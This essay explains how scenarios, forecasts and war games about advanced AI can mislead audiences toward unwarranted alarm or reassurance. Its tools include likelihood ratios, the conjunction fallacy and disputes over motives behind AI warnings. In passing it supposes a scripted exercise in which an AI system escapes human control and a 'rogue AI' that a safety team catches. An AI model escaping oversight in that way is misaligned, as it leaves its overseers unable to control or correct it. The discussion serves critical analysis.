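# The misuse of scenarios about advanced AI to create panic or complacency

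## What scenarios, forecasts and war games are, and what each can show

Scenarios, war games and tabletop exercises are methods for thinking about events that have not happened. Armies, companies and governments use them to test plans, train staff and decide what to prepare for. Researchers increasingly apply them to computing. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) counted 15 papers using such methods in 2024, compared with about two a year from 2015 to 2020. More than a third of the papers it reviewed concerned artificial intelligence (AI). These methods describe what might happen, but readers often think they describe what will happen, and can come away more frightened or more relaxed than the evidence warrants.

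Within about a year, the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell treated an imagined disruption of the oil supply as a possibility, a basis for plans and a prediction. In September 1972 its planners showed top management six possible futures, three of which included the disruption, around 1975. Shell then asked its main operating companies to check their strategies against it. By 1973 the planners thought the disruption was bound to come and were unsure only of its timing and size. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), written by the man who ran the planning, gives reasons for each step. Someone who saw only the description of the disruption could not have told which of these three ways Shell was treating it.

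### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a description of one way the future could unfold, which need not be the likely way. Scholars have complained for decades that nobody agrees on the word. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, checked the complaint by collecting 77 definitions from the planning literature and counting the words in them. They found a good deal of agreement. A scenario concerns the future and forces largely outside its users' control. It takes the form of a story, it is possible and plausible, and it belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. "Possible" turns up 26 times and "plausible" 19 times, while neither "likely" nor "probable" is among the 26 commonest terms. (Most of the definitions came from one school of planning, which prizes plausibility. Other schools do work with probable futures, so the absence is weaker evidence than it looks.)

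The word "plausible" causes confusion because in ordinary speech it can suggest "likely", whereas planners mean only that a scenario can happen. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on software that generates scenarios, sets out the usual criteria: a scenario should be plausible in this sense, internally consistent, relevant to the decision at hand and challenging to what the organisation expects. An improbable story can meet all of these. The last criterion even pushes scenario writers away from the future that most people in the room think most likely.

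A forecast states how likely something is, or when it will happen, in a way that people can later score. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days, and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. The weather on any one of those days is little evidence either way. Some questions, though, have no outcomes yet to score forecasts against. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. It finds that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration. Forecasts can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform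 people at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Forecasters have since moved their dates earlier, but a 69-year gap between the answers to two fairly similar questions is a reason to treat any single date with care.

In practice, scenarios and forecasts mix. AI 2027, published in 2025, is a scenario about advanced AI, but it gives dates for its events that readers can check as if they were forecasts.

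### Three questions about the future

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by the question the user wants answered. Predictive scenarios are about what will happen, exploratory scenarios are about what can happen, and normative scenarios are about how to reach a particular target. Someone writing a normative scenario therefore starts with a future they recommend and works out how to reach it.

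Börjeson and colleagues count predictive work as a type of scenario because many practitioners use the word that way, though they acknowledge that early scenario writers would have refused to call it one. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "scenario" whether the author expects the events to happen. And because the classification depends on the user's question, the same document can be one type of scenario for its author and another for a reader. A city's engineers may write a flood scenario to find out which pumps would fail, while a resident who reads about it in the newspaper may want to know whether to sell the house.

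Two other kinds of scenario are common in policy work. A baseline scenario describes what happens if nobody takes new action, and analysts use it to measure the effect of acting. Analysts choose a worst-case scenario for its severity, not its likelihood. People easily misread baselines. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 computer study of population and resources, projected where the world was heading if no profound change occurred. Goeminne and Mutombo's *The field of scenarios* attributes most of the distrust that met the study to a misunderstanding of what such information is for.

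Someone has to choose which futures to write down, whatever the type. Barnett and colleagues quote the futures scholar Cynthia Selin: "in the end scenarios are always selective and political". That seems as true of reassuring scenarios as of alarming ones.

### War games and tabletop exercises

A war game is an exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis, without moving real forces, and rules or judges determine the results. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2019) adopts the game designer Peter Perla's definition, in which events in the game affect the players' decisions and are affected by them. This distinguishes a war game from a scenario, whose author controls every step, and from a computer simulation. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* reserves the term for exercises in which people make the decisions, however much software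 helps to work out the results.

Working out the results of each move is called adjudication. An expert may decide what happens, the players may agree on it among themselves, or the organisers may consult combat tables or run a model. According to NATO's handbook, the method mainly needs to be credible to players and sponsors. The handbook warns that tables from the industrial age would undermine confidence in a game about future digital combat.

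A tabletop exercise is a short, discussion-based game in which players respond to a crisis set by the organisers. Usage varies, but GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, treats tabletop exercises as a kind of war game that helps participants find gaps in capability. The NATO handbook describes a similar format, the seminar game, as a guided discussion with no formal adjudication. The players in such a game may agree on a response without anyone working out whether it would have succeeded.

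Games also differ in purpose. Learning games give players practice in making decisions, while analytic games give a sponsor information from the decisions players make. Designers of a learning game build in the lesson and may limit the opponent's options to ensure that players encounter it. This is reasonable in training, just as a flight simulator can usefully fail an engine in every session even though engines don't usually fail. In an analytic game, the same design could make the results misleading. Most games have elements of both, according to the handbook, so a reader who hears only the result may not know how much of it the designers wrote in advance.

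### Kahn, Wack and the uses of a story

Scenario planning began in military work after the Second World War. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, described different paths that could lead to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. The word "scenario" came from film. By one account, repeated by Spaniol and Rowland, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it after Hollywood had switched to "screenplay", and Kahn liked it because it emphasised storytelling more than forecasting. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, reports that Kahn consistently called his scenarios hypothetical and saw no use for probabilities in them. Planners still argue over whether that was wise. Kahn wanted the Air Force to see that different sequences of events could lead to different outcomes, some of them desirable.

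Pierre Wack, an economist and former magazine editor, took up Kahn's approach at Shell. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell brought him in to secure the attention of its most senior executives. The 1972 scenarios interested them, but over the following months Wack found that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. A good document was not enough, so he changed his aim. "Our real target was the microcosms of our decision makers", he wrote, meaning the models of the world that managers carry in their heads.

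Wack openly said that this meant destroying the existing model. The three 1972 scenarios without a disruption existed largely for that purpose. The planners called one of them "three miracles". For it to happen, every region had to make huge oil finds at once, producing countries had to be content to drain their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident could create a need for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of the necessary finds at about 30% in each region, but very low in all of them together. The scenario let managers who wanted to keep ordering tankers see what they had to assume.

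Persuasion has therefore been part of scenario planning since its early days in business, and trying to change minds is not in itself a sign of bad faith. Wack had an analysis of the oil market that he could show to anyone at Shell who doubted him.

### From possible to probable

A coherent scenario can rebut the claim that something cannot happen. It can also expose a weak plan. If a company would run out of cash in the imagined future, its plan depends on that future not happening. Neither use requires knowing how likely the scenario is. Shell's 1973 work included two "phantom" scenarios in which the oil disruption came five or fifteen years late. The planners thought these scenarios were illusory, but used them to measure how much the company would regret having prepared too early.

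Coherence alone does not show that a scenario is likely. Ten coherent but mutually exclusive scenarios can all be possible, but at most one can be more likely than not, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. Abdelwahed and colleagues gave the Polyscene software the relations among six countries as of January 2021 and had it generate every outcome it could reach within five events. Its scenarios included wars between five of the fifteen possible pairs of countries. Three wars broke out among the six countries by January 2026, and all three were in the set. That is a respectable result for a tool meant to stop planners overlooking possibilities, though the researchers ran the test when the wars had already happened. But the software does not rank its scenarios by likelihood, so a planner in 2021 could not have learned from the set which pairs would fight.

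Evidence for how probable a scenario is has to come from outside the scenario. In Wack's example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper basin of the Ganges, people know that high water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad some days later. Shell's planners similarly moved from "possible" to "bound to happen" after studying reserves, production limits, import demand and how much revenue each producing country could usefully spend.

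Shell's planners correctly foresaw the disruption, which came in the autumn of 1973, but got its date wrong. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that their scenarios dealt with supply and producers' revenues, not with the war that preceded the embargo. This is also a famous success recounted by the person responsible for it, so it is poor evidence that scenario planning predicts well in general. According to Harvard Business Review, Shell's method was never really about prediction.

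An unlikely scenario may still deserve a plan. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for AGI as they do for a conflict over Taiwan, because the possible consequences justify it even if officials think the event improbable. This is a sound reason to spend money on preparation, but it isn't evidence that AGI is likely.

### What a game is evidence for

A war game shows how a particular group of players acted under a particular set of rules. According to the NATO handbook, war games are not reproducible, do not predict, are only as good as their participants, and cannot validate a plan by themselves. Sarma and colleagues mention a set of AGI exercises from 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with the definition of AGI they used and how much time they thought they had. A headline about what "the experts" recommended would therefore have largely reflected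 the experts' assumptions.

Rubel nevertheless holds that people gain knowledge from any game, whatever its purpose. The two positions are compatible so long as one asks which claim the knowledge bears on. A quantity called the likelihood ratio makes that question exact. It measures how much more probable a result is if a claim is true than if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the claim is true) ÷ P(result, if the claim is false)

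To update a belief, a reader multiplies the odds they gave the claim beforehand by this ratio. For example, a war game might test the claim that a new military doctrine works, but with judges who favour the home side so heavily that it wins 95% of the time whether or not the doctrine works. With these invented numbers, the ratio for a victory is 0.95 ÷ 0.95, which is 1. A reader who began at 50% stays at 50%, so the victory is no evidence about the doctrine. A defeat is no evidence either, since 0.05 ÷ 0.05 is also 1, and playing the game twenty times would not help because each result would still have a ratio of 1.

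In a fairer game, the home side wins 80% of the time if the doctrine works and 20% of the time if it does not, so a victory is four times as likely if the doctrine works. After a victory, the reader who began at even odds moves to 4 to 1, or 80%. A sceptic who began at 10% moves from odds of 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, or about 31%, and may reasonably still doubt the doctrine.

The rigged game has the higher win rate, but interpreting that rate requires knowing how often the home side would have won with a bad doctrine, which the final score doesn't show. The same arithmetic applies to alarming results. If the script of a tabletop exercise makes an AI system escape human control in 95% of runs, however safe or dangerous such systems really are, the ratio is again 1.

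Nobody can look up these probabilities for a real game, or measure them by simple repetition, because no two games are alike. A reader has to estimate them separately for each claim, by asking who decided the outcomes and whether the players could have lost. Suppose the players in the rigged game discover that the plan provides no fuel for the return journey. They are far more likely to discover this if the plan has that gap than if it does not, and the judges' favouritism over who wins does not change that.

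By this test, the existence of a written scenario is weak evidence that it will happen. A competent author can write a coherent account of an unlikely future about as easily as of a likely one, so the ratio is close to 1. It rises only if the scenario includes material the author could not have made up, such as Shell's figures for reserves and production.

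## When a scenario is misused: the definition and the hard cases

A weaponised scenario is one that somebody designs, chooses or frames to serve a conclusion they have already reached, so that its audience believes more than it supports. Three conditions have to hold together:

1. Somebody settled on the conclusion beforehand, and would have kept it whatever the work on the scenario turned up.
2. They designed, picked or framed the scenario to serve that conclusion.
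3. The scenario leads its audience past warranted credence, the degree of belief that the available evidence supports. "Past" can mean too high or too low.

Plenty of honest work meets the first two conditions. Shell's planners met both with their "three miracles" scenario, but it wasn't misuse, because their analysis of the oil market supported the doubts they wanted to raise.

The conditions describe what a person does with a scenario, so one person may use a text harmlessly while another misuses it. The person who misuses it need not be its author. For example, a sponsor who commissions ten scenarios and publishes only the most frightening or most soothing one can meet the second condition.

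### Panic and complacency as errors of calibration

The misuse of a scenario produces manufactured panic when it leaves people more alarmed than the evidence warrants, and manufactured complacency when it leaves them more reassured than the evidence warrants. Both are errors about how likely something is, and a person's mood is a poor guide to whether they have made one.

Suppose the best engineering evidence gives a dam a 2% chance of failing tonight. A resident of the valley who believes that figure, and drives off in the dark with the children crying in the back seat, is frightened and well calibrated. Her neighbour puts the chance at one in a million and goes to bed. He is calm and wrong, and he is still wrong if the dam holds. A third resident, who is certain that the dam will burst, has panicked in this sense however quietly he packs. (Leaving is sensible at 2% because the possible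 loss is so large. That is a fact about the stakes and doesn't make the failure any more likely.)

Nobody has a figure like that for advanced AI, so the third condition is hard to apply directly. It is often easier to compare how much an audience's confidence changed with how much the evidence justified. If a press release about the rigged war game raises readers' confidence in the new doctrine from 50% to 80%, it has misled them by 30 points, and we can tell this without knowing whether the doctrine works. The same applies to a reassuring exercise scripted so that the safety team always catches the rogue AI.

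### Error, advocacy, fiction and warning

In autumn 2025 Bernie Sanders, a US senator, released a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs in ten years. According to Scherer's *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, the key source was ChatGPT, which the senator's staff had asked to go through federal job descriptions and estimate which occupations were most vulnerable. If they took its answer at face value, this was an honest error, and a correction would be the right response. It would have been misuse if they had tried several methods and printed the biggest number, or had kept using the figure after learning how weak it was. Scherer's account gives no evidence that they did either.

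When a normative scenario is labelled as a recommendation, readers know it is advocacy and can discount it, as they would a barrister's closing speech. The same document is misleading when someone presents it as neutral analysis.

Fiction becomes a claim about likelihood only when somebody offers it as evidence. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) accuses AI executives of roughly this, arguing that their talk of existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) draws more on *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. If he is right, the executives are at fault rather than the films.

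A justified warning leaves people with beliefs that roughly match the evidence. It can be forceful, and it doesn't have to come true. On the figures above, someone who warns the valley's residents of a 2% risk will see the dam hold 49 times out of 50.

### Hard cases

Suppose a hydrologist publishes a worst-case flood map along with the flood's probability, one in a thousand per year, and a newspaper prints the map without the probability. The hydrologist has not misused the scenario, though she could have put the number on the map itself, where an editor would have had to cut it out.

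A milder case involves Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In a June 2026 essay he wrote that "there may come a time, perhaps relatively soon" when the most powerful AI systems resemble nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons. Eric Miller, a technology adviser, quoted the hedge in full in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), but under a headline about "doomsday fears". A reader who saw only the headline would think Amodei was more certain than he was. The exaggeration helps the case for calm because an overstated warning is easier to dismiss.

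Suppose the doctrine in the rigged war game really does work, and the victory raises the general staff's confidence in it from 50% to 90%. This is still misuse, even though it moved them closer to the truth, because how confident they should be depends on the evidence they had, and the game gave them none. It can also do practical harm, because if someone leaks the judges' instructions, the staff may throw out a doctrine they should have kept.

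Cases of good faith are harder. An author who believes a danger is real may write a frightening scenario to get people to act. That meets the first two conditions, so whether the scenario is misused depends on the third. An author who leaves out how unlikely the events are, because readers would otherwise do less, misuses the scenario even if sincere. An official who plays down an epidemic to prevent panic buying does the same thing toward complacency, with equally good motives. The same test applies to AI 2027. Its aim of prompting action shouldn't count against it if readers come away no surer of the events it describes than the evidence allows.

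Opposing camps can also use the same story. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, quotes Lee Vinsel's complaint about critics who keep the promoters' picture of a technology's future but turn its benefits into harms. Scherer makes a similar complaint about Sanders, who in his view adopted the industry's belief in an imminent transformation while attacking the industry. (Scherer's own low estimate of what AI can do has dated badly, but his complaint doesn't depend on it.) Each camp's use of the story has to be judged separately. If Sanders got the premise from the companies, his repeating it adds no evidence, even though agreement between opponents may look like corroboration.

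The same story can produce panic about one thing and complacency about another. According to Kayser-Bril, European politicians were discussing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes in 2023 when AI executives began to warn of extinction. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the executives' framing and seconds later praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. The sequence suggests a link but doesn't show that the first remark led to the second. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story worked than met in secret to plan it.

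### Stories with only one future

Authors can also overstate a case by writing "will" where the evidence supports "might". Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked for this in three manifestos about AI, one from each of three rival camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that AI more capable than humans would wipe humanity out. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects free markets and technology to solve every material problem. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is concerned with the harm AI does to marginalised people. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared each text's vision of the future, its view of society, the role it gives science and how much room it leaves for human choice.

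Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that the texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR leave governments with too few options to consider, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. The remedy is an international "off switch" for MIRI, unregulated innovation for Andreessen and grassroots control for DAIR.

The finding is narrower than it may sound. Three texts are a small sample, and a manifesto is the most likely place to find certainty. DAIR explicitly rejects the idea that technology has a set course, so the charge against its text rests on an inference from its account of how power works. The word "unless" also matters, because "The dam will fail unless someone repairs it" is a baseline scenario with a recommendation attached, which is fine if the evidence supports both parts. It becomes suspect when the author rules out other repairs without examining them. Anthropic's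 2028 paper, with its two futures, also raises the question of whether alternatives were ruled out this way. Oldenburg and Papyshev studied texts, not readers, so they can't say whether anyone came away believing too much. They see similar assumptions in government policy but leave open how the ideas get there.

They advise treating worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test against experience. They also raise the obvious objection that some catastrophes leave nobody a second chance to learn. They concede that it is unsettled whether AI will offer survivable accidents to learn from, like Three Mile Island, after which nuclear regulators improved their rules.

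### "They gain from alarm, so the alarm is false"

In public arguments about AI scenarios, people often ignore the evidence and question the motives of whoever is giving the warning. In the October 2025 essay *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that AI systems show signs of something complex inside them that nobody can fully explain or predict, which he called "inherently very scary". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a dominant company shapes the rules to protect itself instead of the public.

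A related charge is that warnings of doom help sell AI, because saying that a product could end civilisation implies that it is very powerful. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch".

Laid out in steps, the argument that many readers take from these charges is:

1. The authors gain if people are alarmed.
2. People who gain from a belief spread it whether or not it is true.
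3. So the authors would have raised the alarm whether or not the danger was real, and their alarm is no evidence of it.
4. So the danger is not real.

Miller's article makes the fullest case for step 1. Amodei wants the government to be able to block advanced models that fail independent tests, which Miller says only rich companies could afford. Detailed compliance rules would also suit companies with the staff to follow them, which a ten-person start-up lacks. Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports Amodei's answer that many of the rules Anthropic has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. Anyone can check this by reading the bills and listing who would have to comply. This may not settle the matter for a company that gives away an advanced model, which might be too big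 for the exemption and still suffer from the rule.

Amodei's critics also disagree about whether the warnings help him. Sacks thinks they help Anthropic by holding back its rivals. The investor Gavin Baker complains that they have turned the public against AI and made business harder for AI companies. Both could be right, but then Anthropic benefits overall only if it gains more from weaker rivals than it loses from a hostile public, and nobody in Kahn's account of the quarrel estimates either amount.

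Step 2 is too strong, because plenty of executives with as much to sell said the opposite. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, said "more hysterical", and Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped in 2018. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote in early 2015, before the company existed, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. His long essay of September 2024 on the coming age of AI did not mention extinction. A cynic can say he used fear to raise money and dropped it once regulation came closer, but he may instead have changed his mind.

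Some people have also issued warnings while giving up jobs in the industry. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in May 2023, before there was a public backlash against AI to exploit. His warning, according to Fortune (2026), "had to work entirely on its own persuasive merits". People who resign may still want attention or a book contract, but Hinton had no obvious market to capture.

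Even if steps 1 to 3 are all correct, step 4 does not follow. The warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that companies would be equally likely to issue it whether or not the danger was real. A reader who thought the danger 20% likely should still think so. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by where it came from. A warning should lower a reader's estimate only if companies are more likely to issue it when there is no danger than when there is.

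Kayser-Bril's history offers some support for that. In December 1953 American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. The nuclear industry also always played down the risk of disaster. If makers of dangerous products usually keep quiet, perhaps a company that warns loudly about its product has a harmless one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of companies would warn if the danger were real and 60% if it were not. The ratio is 0.5, and the reader's 20% falls to about 11%, which is still too high to call the warning "false". The history is also evidence only for the first of those numbers. It doesn't show how often makers of harmless products claim that their products might destroy civilisation, and Kayser-Bril himself calls the strategy radically new.

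All this applies to a warning given without evidence. Test results or a record of what a model did have their own likelihood ratio, which depends on whether the company could have produced the same material without the danger, and outsiders often can't tell. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the big laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them. The people with the most to gain therefore also know the most. That is a good reason to demand the evidence and a disclosure of interests, but not to assume the worst or the best.

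The charge of capture can be true even when the danger is real. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram retells the fable of the boy who cried wolf with a boy who is selling shares in Wolf Inc., and reminds readers that the wolf did come in the end, a part most people leave out. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes a more careful case, which does not depend on anyone lying. Anthropic and the government both restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at attacking computer systems. The Stimson Center worries that such restrictions concentrate control of AI in a few firms, while too little money goes into helping societies withstand attacks.

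### Interests in calm

While Sacks was advising the president, he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, The Public's Radio reported. He replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of holdings at a cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflict. Andreessen's firm, along with OpenAI and Google, lobbied for an executive order against state AI laws. If "calm" replaced "alarm" in the four steps, they would lead to the conclusion that Sacks's and Andreessen's reassurances are false, but the reasoning would be just as bad.

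People are more informative witnesses when they speak against their own inclinations, as the Trump administration did for a time. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors. By May 2026, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release, an idea close to one Trump had scrapped on returning to office. They had changed their minds because of Anthropic's Mythos model. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their own models.

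(Platformer's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The account of the officials' discussions, though, comes from *The New York Times*.)

These officials had mocked such fears and were defending in court their decision to label Anthropic a risk to the government's supply chain, so they had little reason to exaggerate what its model could do. Their alarm is therefore better evidence than Anthropic's own, at least about hacking, which is what alarmed them, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction. The officials also had interests of their own, since a government that can hold back a model can also punish a company whose model it finds too "woke". Platformer's author thinks this worry is partly justified.

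The change did not fully last. Sacks left his post in March 2026 to co-chair the president's science and technology council, and in September he told the laboratories to slow down on their own. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that he wanted product liability, under which makers pay for the harm they cause, instead of government approval. That month Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, attacked Trump for saying that no regulation was needed. Sacks also suggested in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fears of AI harming people were overblown, saying, "I think this is becoming a panic." To show that the fears are overblown, he would have to say how likely people think the harm is and how likely the evidence suggests it is.

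## Why a detailed story about the future seems more likely than it is

At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, about events in the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. (These are geometric means, which stop a few high answers from dominating.)

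The two averages cannot both be right. Every future that contains the invasion and the suspension also contains the suspension, so:

P(invasion and suspension) ≤ P(suspension)

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating a combination of events as more probable than one of the events in it. None of the forecasters contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. Readers of a published scenario are in the same position, since authors rarely present the outcome alone beside the full story and ask how probable each is.

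Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened. A break in relations seems quite likely if Soviet tanks are already in Poland, and people then don't lower their estimate enough to allow for the chance that the tanks never invade. Motives have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, then asked students to rank what the police might discover about him. When one item on the list was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the item was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did, although this version excludes killings for any other reason. A motive raised the estimate most reliably if it was plausible and had not already occurred to the reader. Scenario writers look for links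 of this kind because planners want scenarios to challenge an organisation's expectations.

These results show that at least one of each pair of estimates was wrong, but not which. The forecasters who answered 0.14% may not have thought of Poland. In that case the story reminded the other group of a real danger, and the sensible correction would be to raise the estimate for the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman also chose their problems to produce the error, so the results don't show how often people make it in ordinary life.

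The error can grow with the length of the story. Take a scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is:

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 (ten times) = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. By the fourth step, the chance is 41%, so the story is already more likely to fail than to hold. A reader who asks "would that happen next?" at each step can honestly answer "probably" ten times and finish far too confident in the ending.

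### One story and many routes

The 11% is the probability of that particular story, but readers usually care more about its outcome. The ten steps might lead to a national blackout through a cyberattack, but a storm, a faulty software update or a fire at a substation might also cause one. If those other routes add up to another 25%, the blackout is 36% likely. An outcome is therefore at least as likely as any one story that leads to it. Tversky and Kahneman accept this use of scenarios to set bounds on a probability, and say scenarios can also stimulate the imagination and establish that something is feasible. They object to scenarios as the main way of estimating a probability.

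Reassuring stories can also seem more likely than they are. When people judge probability by telling themselves a story, an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seems more likely to them than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. A plan for keeping an AI system safe might have ten steps, including noticing bad behaviour, finding the cause, fixing it and confirming the fix. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the plan has an 89% chance of failing, even though no single account of the failure sounds likely. The same arithmetic applies to a disaster story that needs every step to happen as described.

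Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps is easy to abuse. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely, has a probability of about 11%. A sceptic can split each step in two, give every half 80% out of habit, and bring the total down to about 1% without learning anything about the world. If a whole step is 80% likely, two equally likely halves must each be about 89% likely. People also forget to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. A power line that rarely fails on an ordinary day is much more likely to fail after a storm has brought down the two beside it. And if the outcome would happen just as well without a step, including that step lowers the probability of the story but not of the outcome.

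Another advantage of detail is that it gives critics something specific to dispute. An official who warns that AI "could destabilise the economy" has said almost nothing that an economist could dispute. AI 2027 and the Citrini essay, a 2026 story about AI and economic collapse, each describe a sequence of events, so a critic who finds a step implausible can say which one. Shell used detail in its "three miracles" scenario to make a comfortable future less believable.

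Detail can also reveal practical problems. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) gives the example of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. The exercise showed that hospitals lacked spare capacity and that state and federal authorities would clash over policy. A general discussion of bioterrorism could easily have missed both problems.

### Imagining an event and fixing on it

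People may find an event more likely just because they have pictured it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it as more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but predictions of the team's record did not show the same effect.

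Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined event, but this added nothing to the effect of imagining it. He therefore attributed that effect to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind.

In a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think it more likely that this would happen to them. The effect can extend to behaviour. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) reviews this work and adds that the effect depends on how easy the thing is to picture. Trying to imagine something that is hard to picture can make it seem less likely.

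Software can now help tailor a story to each reader. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write about a future event as if it had happened to them. In two randomised experiments with about 1,900 participants, people wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist's appointment because of cuts to science funding, or about a cyberattack on satellites. The risk felt closer after writing their own story than after reading an expert's, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations.

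In experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, attitudes to policy moved by 0.54 standard deviations on satellites but only 0.16 on science funding, and they moved more among people who knew little about the subject. Neither topic was AI risk, and the researchers did not ask participants how likely they thought the events were. The experiments show that six minutes of writing can change how a remote event feels, but not that the stories misled anybody, because a risk can feel close without seeming likely.

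Once people have an estimate in mind, they tend to adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Montgomery and Nelson argue that this is most likely when planners work from a single scenario. If a ministry's only study of AI describes an attack on the power grid, later discussions may focus on protecting the grid without anyone asking whether it was the most likely target.

Using several scenarios is the standard remedy, but officials may still settle on the one they find most convincing. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the evidence that scenario planning counters anchoring and tunnel vision is mixed. An organisation that has written four scenarios can't assume it has corrected its biases, and making that assumption may leave it more confident than before.

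Changing the question sometimes works better. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure than the first. The error rate fell to 25% when they asked about the number of men out of 100. It fell to 11% when they also asked students to estimate first how many of the 100 were over 55. A scenario's readers could likewise estimate how many of 100 possible futures contain the outcome before they estimate how many contain the whole story. (The survey questions were one sentence long, so the trick may help less with a fifty-page scenario.)

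### Harms that make poor stories

Some harms are hard to picture because they are spread across many small events. Suppose diagnostic software causes each of 2,000 hospitals to miss one more serious illness a month. That is 24,000 missed illnesses a year, but no hospital sees anything unusual and no minister faces an urgent decision, so it would be hard to write a detailed scenario about it. If people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it, they will underrate harms like this one and become complacent even if no one misleads them.

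An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the vivid stories in Nick Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's books on advanced AI make the subject very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. Montgomery and Nelson cite a military example from the scholar Nancy Kanwisher. In 1960, 90% of RAND's scenarios of nuclear war began with a surprise attack on the United States, an event she considers highly unlikely. Preparing for such an attack meant keeping weapons ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental launch more likely.

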